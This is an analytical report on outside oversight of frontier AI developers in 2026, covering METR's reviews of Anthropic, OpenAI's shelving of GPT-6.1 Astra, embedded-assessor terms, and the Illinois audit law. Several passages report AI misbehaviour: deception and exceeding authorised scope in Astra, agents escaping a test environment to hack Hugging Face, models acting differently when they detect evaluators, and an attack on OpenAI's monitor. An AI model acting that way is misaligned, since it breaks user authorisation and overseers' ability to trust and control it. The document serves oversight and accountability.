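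Anthropic also used a new test, CoBench, in which models try to find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It excluded problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This is better evidence than a survey with one low answer, because readers can compare scores across models. But Anthropic chose both the problems and the 85% mark. It also said that it was less confident in its overall assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

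Anthropic also changed some of its standards. Its policy had set a threshold for AI that could "significantly help" people develop new biological or chemical weapons. Since May, the threshold has been AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help such people but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic's reason was that the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind. That may be true, but a threshold is much less useful if the company can revise it as its models approach it.

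In the August report, Anthropic also revised a February rating from "very low" to "low" after discovering a gap in its safeguards against weapons misuse. A reviewer can find a weak survey question by reading about the survey, but can't tell whether filters were switched on from a document that says they are in place.

### Who reviewed the August report

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review of the August report when Anthropic published it. METR later reviewed two sections of the report.

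Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check whether the argument made sense, but not compare it with the underlying records.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. This time METR had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

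This disagreement matters because Anthropic's policy lists protections that the company plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold, including stronger security against theft and comprehensive logs of how it develops AI. If the models had crossed the threshold by July, those protections were due by then. METR's finding came almost four months after the date it concerned and nearly three months after Anthropic published the report, which is a long time to be unsure whether the models have crossed the threshold when the company's research is speeding up.

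### OpenAI's decision not to release a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the company's reasons. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

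Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. The combination is worrying because a programming agent could delete files it was not supposed to touch and report that it changed nothing, and the user might not find out until the backup is gone. If the agent admitted the deletion, the user could restore the files.

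Jain's public account described these faults in general terms. To check the decision, an outsider would need the test scenarios, the number of runs, both models' scores and the passing score OpenAI required. If the older model exceeded its instructions in 10 of 500 runs and the new one did so in 14 of 500, the difference could easily be chance. If the new one did so in 25, the rate would have risen from 2% to 5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points. Both results fit the description "worse than its predecessor", but only the second would be a good reason to cancel a launch.

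Outsiders also could not test GPT-6.1 Astra themselves unless OpenAI gave them access, because the company never released the model. METR, by contrast, had been able to compare Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 with its own results and with months of public experience with the model.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release looks sound, and wrongly withholding a model harms the public much less than wrongly releasing one. The decision is also evidence that OpenAI's tests can change what the company does. Bank supervisors used to look for the same kind of evidence when they asked whether a validation had ever led a bank to change a model. Anthropic was more open in its February report, but it was defending a model already on sale, so the report could not provide this kind of evidence.

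Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. The same company could decide differently about its next model, when it might face more pressure from competitors. An outsider who does not know how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed would also struggle to tell whether a later model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standards.

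## Outside assessors at AI companies: access, redaction and the right to publish

Outside assessors need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model or the private evidence about a released one, and the company can attach conditions. The value of the review depends on what the assessors can see, who pays them, and who may redact their findings, block publication or withdraw. These terms changed considerably during 2026.

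### A review the company could veto

When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement and let it question staff in a shared Slack channel. METR also drew on material from its earlier review of the sabotage report, including written answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. In a 2025 review, METR had interviewed key employees as well.

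METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the February review before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto the whole review, but it did neither. METR was free to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public could have asked why it never appeared.

A company can influence a review without using its veto, because assessors may soften one criticism to be sure of publishing the rest. METR still called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, so it can't have softened its criticism much. METR said it wanted companies to have only redaction rights in future. Anthropic nevertheless held a veto over the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October, because they had started work under the old terms. Anthropic again made no redactions.

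### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public details could be published, and then wrote the public report.

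No company could veto the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments. But a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its own information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

Suppose ten companies join such a pilot and three have serious safety problems. If two of those three leave silently, the public report will describe problems at one company in eight instead of three in ten. Employers in New York can make the public record misleading in a similar way by paying for a bias audit and not posting it.

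The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR says its need for good working relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

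METR sometimes held back unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Leaving out claims that can't be defended is good practice, but an assessor with the legal power to demand evidence might have been able to establish whether these were true. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

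### From finished models to work inside the company

Testing a finished model gives an assessor much less information. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 difficult software tasks through an API, the connection that customers' programs use, with a small amount of extra information. The model did too well on these tasks for them to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information before saying so with more confidence.

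In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued that nobody could have caught this by testing a final version, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls instead for assessors who work inside the company with the same access as its employees.

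Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this kind of access on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. Amodei compared the assessors to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Assessors who work inside a company still face the problem that models can behave differently when tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which models tended to answer more cautiously when they identified the user as AI company staff. The effects were small on average, but an assessor using a company account might see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

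### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Amodei had promised that the company would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

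The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

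METR had much deeper access than in its February review, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust. This was a particular problem because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers lose little when a trusted assessor reports a simple count of failed tests without showing the underlying evidence, but other experts need to see evidence that they could reasonably interpret differently.

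Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to rely on auditors to verify companies' claims in private, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. This is convincing for ambiguous evidence about risk, but less so for details of training methods that a competitor could copy. Anthropic could instead let a second independent team study the same confidential details and publish its own conclusion.

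### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for each:

| Assessor | Main task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
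| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training | Model internals |

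Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has agreed to let it study. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers can't withhold any of them.

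The main weakness is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, would presumably fall under this rule if Transluce tested it. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users in 5% of tests, the committee would know but the public would not, and other outsiders couldn't test the model themselves.

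OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information and delays to publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the company set out its principles for outside assessors in September, it asked for time to fix problems before they became public. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for evidence that a model is unsafe to release, because the company might release the model in the meantime.

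Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

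Assessors can still find faults with limited access. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. But they knew which system to attack, and access to the company's employees and their conversations with each other is more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to include in the scope.

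### What employees can tell an assessor

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can ask OpenAI to approve more people.

Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumors, but asking for confirmation may alert the company that somebody has talked.

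The reported dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers had recently given employees a reason to be careful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling information in an open letter a week later.

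*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak reported being dismissed, according to what Korbak was told, for how they had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. The letter said Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

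An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. The researchers also said that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible even if OpenAI acted properly. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong has a reason to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff exactly where the limits are.

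Approving employees in advance may help, because it gives them clear permission to talk to assessors, but it also gives everyone else a reason to stay silent. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to question a company's staff, whereas the assessors at OpenAI need the company's consent.

### Payment and independence

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace. METR relies on donors and reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These arrangements avoid the most obvious conflict of interest in New York's bias audits, where the client usually pays the auditor.

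An unpaid assessor can have other reasons to be lenient. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants and has too few staff. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies and warns that assessors who share an office with employees may become their friends. Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all. Companies therefore can't solve this problem simply by keeping the two groups apart, but rotating the assessors would help.

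METR has so far been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, most recently over whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Gyges is more persuasive about authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it chooses, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right to inspect a bank.

Ownership can also be a problem, because an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it examines has a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the company down.

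### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Its contributors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who stand to benefit from wider access for auditors.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Access and reliance on the company | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
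| AAL-1 | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up | Limited inside access; relies heavily on what the company provides | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks as a whole | More non-public information; relies less on the company's statements | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The same, with greater confidence | Deeper access; takes fewer assumptions for granted | No |
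| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Enough access to rule out such deception | No |

Access can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies with the most advanced systems. They also want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

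The 2026 arrangements fit this scale only roughly:

| Arrangement | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5 | AAL-1 at most | One model and little inside information |
| METR's review of the February report | AAL-1 | Relied largely on Anthropic's written evidence |
| Four-company pilot | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Examined companies' internal use of AI, but only one kind of risk |
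| METR's staff at Anthropic | Closest to AAL-2 | Broad access, though the first assessment covered only the speed of research |
| Apollo and METR at OpenAI | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Access to training records, within an agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | AAL-1 | A few models and selected tests |

Goodfire is hard to place because its main task is to help OpenAI improve its models, not to verify the company's claims.

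None of these assessors could rule out deliberate deception. For example, if OpenAI deleted the worst transcripts before giving the rest to Transluce, Transluce might never notice. A hash chain would make such deletions harder to hide if OpenAI regularly sent the latest hash to an outsider.

The levels describe how confident the auditor can be, but a reader of a redacted report may have much less evidence. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may have to publish summaries or redacted versions. They recommend giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. OpenAI has agreed to give Transluce's full findings to its board and executives.

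They also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and to expire when those conditions change. This would matter for Apollo's four-month assessment, since OpenAI could start using a new model before Apollo has finished reporting on the old one.

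## Illinois's audit law and the other rules for frontier developers

METR, Apollo and Transluce examine AI companies only with the companies' consent. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already passed laws requiring these developers to publish safety plans, but Illinois was the first state to require an outside check on whether developers follow their plans.

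### Which developers the Act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Engineers often estimate this number as 6 × parameters × training tokens (words or parts of words). A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens would take about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

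A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would count as large if a company with $600 million controlled it. Most of the duties, including the audit, apply only to large frontier developers.

The Act deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

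- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Biased hiring and addiction to chatbots therefore fall outside the Act, however many people they affect.

### The framework and the release report

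From 1 January 2028 a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The Act lists ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. It only requires the company to describe its approach to each topic and sets no thresholds itself. Another topic is the use of outside evaluators. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the same item in the California and New York laws a "self-described policy commitment".

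The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. A developer could still loosen a threshold that its models were about to cross, as long as it explained the change within those 30 days.

The Act also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Because the company may publish the report on release, nobody outside the company has to read it first, and the Act does not give Illinois the power to refuse permission that the FDA has.

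A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report, because the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to others. But every three months, or on another schedule, a large developer must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will probably not see them.

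### The terms of the annual audit

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Section 10(d) sets out the audit requirements but leaves several practical questions open.

| | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated ability to do the audit, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | How an auditor demonstrates it |
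| Independence | No financial interest between auditor and developer, and no fee that depends on the result | Whether selling the developer other services counts as a financial interest |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Who settles a dispute about what is necessary |
| Security | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to work on its premises | How the auditor keeps evidence for its findings |
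| Publication | A summary and a redacted report on the developer's website within 30 days of receiving the report | When the auditor must deliver the report |
| Retention | The developer keeps an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years | Whether the auditor may keep one |

In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements where applicable. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the audit staff and any conflicts of interest and describes the methods used and the information reviewed.

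The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the audit is a second-party review, like most of New York City's bias audits. The rule on fees prevents a company from paying extra for a clean report, but the company can still choose a more lenient auditor the next year.

The audit covers compliance with Section 10, which sets the rules on the framework, transparency reports, misleading statements and summaries of internal risk. The deadlines for reporting safety incidents are in Section 15 and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20, so the audit does not formally cover either. An auditor will probably look at some incidents anyway, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

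The state receives only the redacted report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one. The Act exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public-records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain them sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit.

### What a clean audit would mean

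The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe. For example, a company's framework might require it to test each new model with 100 questions about making biological weapons. If the model answers more than 60 correctly, the company must add safeguards and get approval from its head of safety. If the next model answered 72 correctly, the auditor would check that the company tested the version it released and added the safeguards, and that the head of safety approved the release and could have refused.

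The auditor would not have to assess whether 60 was the right limit or whether the questions measured anything useful. A competitor with a limit of 90 could release an equally dangerous model without the extra safeguards and get an equally clean audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this point in defending the law, calling the audit relatively modest because it does not evaluate a model's abilities or whether its safeguards are adequate.

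The law firm Cooley describes AI audits as requiring companies to substantiate their judgements about model safety and demonstrate that safeguards work. The enacted text does not require audits to go that far, though a good auditor might. Akerman, another law firm, loosely compares the Act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it.

The audit comes closest to questions of safety when it checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements. If the competitor said publicly that its model could not help with biological weapons, although the model had answered 72 of the 100 questions correctly, the auditor would have to consider whether the company had broken Section 10. But METR's main objection to Anthropic's February report, that a "<50%" answer can't establish a very low risk, would probably not appear in an Illinois audit, because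 a company can follow its framework exactly even when its reasoning is poor.

Even a check of procedures leaves some uncertainty if the auditor examines only a sample. Suppose the framework requires a signed approval for each of 200 internal uses of a new model, and the auditor picks 30 at random and finds every signature. If 17 of the 200 approvals were missing, the auditor would still have about a 6% chance of picking none of those 17 uses. The auditor should therefore check every decision that could lead to a catastrophe and sample only the routine ones.

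There is good reason not to demand a verdict on safety yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An auditor who had to certify a model as safe would often be guessing, and the certificate could give people false reassurance. But Illinois could have asked for more than it did without requiring a verdict. Auditors could report, for example, which of a company's tests had become so easy that they could no longer reveal a dangerous ability, as happened with Anthropic's research tasks.

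### False statements, redactions and fines

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were both reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. A company that honestly relied on a sound test would probably be protected if the test turned out to be wrong. It would have a much weaker defence if its engineers had already reported that the test was broken.

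The developer may redact published documents, including the audit report, where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act doesn't give the auditor a say in the redactions or require anyone to check them. METR negotiated the right to say publicly whether its findings at Anthropic depended on redacted evidence, and auditors in Illinois could ask for the same right in their contracts.

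The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer can be fined for failing to get the audit, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $3 million in about 80 minutes, so the fine is a weak deterrent, and the publicity may matter more. The law firm Cooley warns companies that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in court.

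All frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act's main penalty clause sets fines only for large frontier developers.

### The standards borrowed from accounting

The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants have used the term "generally accepted auditing standards" since the 1940s for their rules on training, independence, planning, evidence and reporting. A financial auditor applies these rules to accounts that the company prepares under separate accounting standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, sets the standards for audits of public companies and inspects the firms that conduct them.

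An auditor can plan the work, sample records and interview staff at an AI company much as at a bank. The criteria are harder to carry over. Shared accounting standards mean that companies selling the same product for the same price should record the sale in similar ways, but two AI companies with equally dangerous models may have frameworks that require completely different precautions.

Accountants also have a way to judge how serious an error is. They might start with 5% of profit before tax, so for a company that earns $2 billion before tax, errors totalling $100 million would usually be material. Auditors have no such scale for departures from a safety framework. If a company omits one test out of 500, and it was the only test of whether the model could help with biological weapons, the omission could matter more than the other 499 results.

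When accountants certify something other than accounts, their standards call for criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. *Show Your Work* quotes a typical line from developers' existing frameworks, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company could not violate whatever it did. The Act makes this problem worse by fining companies that break their frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises vague. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Such guidance would help most if it also gave examples of promises that an auditor can test.

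The Illinois Act could conflict directly with the oversight board's rules on record-keeping. The board requires auditors to keep their working papers for seven years, in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to follow them, but the Act lets a developer forbid its auditor from copying or keeping materials. One solution would be to store the papers at the developer's office and let the auditor keep a hash of them, which would reveal any later change.

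Financial auditing also shows why the ban on financial interests may be too loose. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress later barred auditors of public companies from selling them many kinds of consulting. Illinois has no such rule, so a firm might try to audit an AI developer while earning more from advising it.

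### The profession that does not exist yet

In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (Korea Times, 2026; first published in the Chicago Tribune), James and Chase Malackowski argue that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". They point out that Illinois has no licence for such auditors and no board to discipline them. Large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation but would have to combine their methods with expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, but they test models and do not certify compliance. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain from a new profession.

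They also argue that many evaluators have research relationships with the companies they would audit, and that the Act forbids this. That overstates the law, which bans financial interests but does not mention research relationships. METR takes no money from Anthropic and could probably qualify as independent, but it would have to learn a different kind of work.

Several technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the audit rule because certified auditors, agreed methods and safety standards did not exist. According to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, the Chamber of Progress called it "all liability and no standards". Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

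*Show Your Work* replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditors and audit methods. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, but suggests that cybersecurity auditors and firms that already audit algorithms could acquire the expertise they lack in time.

The Malackowskis do not consider the gap a flaw in the law. They compare the law to the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they credit with building a profession around company accounts. The comparison is weak because accounting was already a profession by then, far more established than AI auditing is in Illinois now. New York had licensed public accountants since 1896, and many listed companies had their accounts audited before the crash of 1929.

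New York City's bias audits are a more recent example of auditing that began before auditors had agreed on a method. They support the trade groups' concern about inconsistent work, but researchers found the inconsistencies only because employers had to publish the results, so the audits don't show that Illinois should have waited. Illinois's first reports will probably be uneven, and it will help to compare their methods before comparing their conclusions.

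### California, New York and the European code

Most of the Illinois Act's text comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. The European Union addresses the most capable models differently, through its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

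| Rules | Document | Timing | Recipient | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, and a transparency report for each new frontier model | Since January 2026; report by the time of release | The public; incident reports to the state within 15 days | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework and transparency reports | From January 2027; report by the time of release | The public; incident reports to the state within 72 hours | None required |
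| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework, transparency reports and audit report | Transparency reports from 2027, framework and audit from 2028 | The public; redacted audit report and incident reports (within 72 hours) to the state | Annual audit of compliance |
| EU code | Safety framework, and a Model Report for each model that poses systemic risk | Model Report normally before release | The EU's AI Office | Outside evaluators normally test the model, and the AI Office can evaluate it |

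All three states set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

Law firms disagree about New York's thresholds. Latham & Watkins describes them as materially identical to those in the other two states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, reports that New York counts only risks of death or serious injury to at least 100 people, and only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Those figures match the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025. The state has since amended it, which may explain the disagreement.

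Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that under SB 53 California trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can verify. But Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its framework. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

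The Model Report requires more than the American documents do, because a company has to explain why a particular model's remaining risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The AI Office can demand more information and test the model itself, so it can dispute the company's argument that the model is safe enough. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its promises.

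The European code also deals with the shortage of evaluators differently. It excuses a company from outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Illinois Act has no such exception. The European exception is practical, but it gives companies that would prefer no outside testing little reason to help increase the supply of evaluators.

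### California's registry of auditors

California has started to build some of the institutions that Illinois lacks. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI audits. The first, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. These organisations assess AI systems and models, and they must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards.

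The other bill, AB 1405, requires California to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out covered audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Illinois's audits start a year earlier, so the registry will come too late for the first round, but Illinois developers could use it to find auditors for later ones.

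Both California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The California State Assembly analysed an earlier draft of SB 813 that instead let a covered audit assess the AI system or model itself, including against an advanced safety standard. The final definition is closer to the Illinois audit and should be easier for auditors to apply, but it also means that registration will be little evidence that an auditor can judge a dangerous model.

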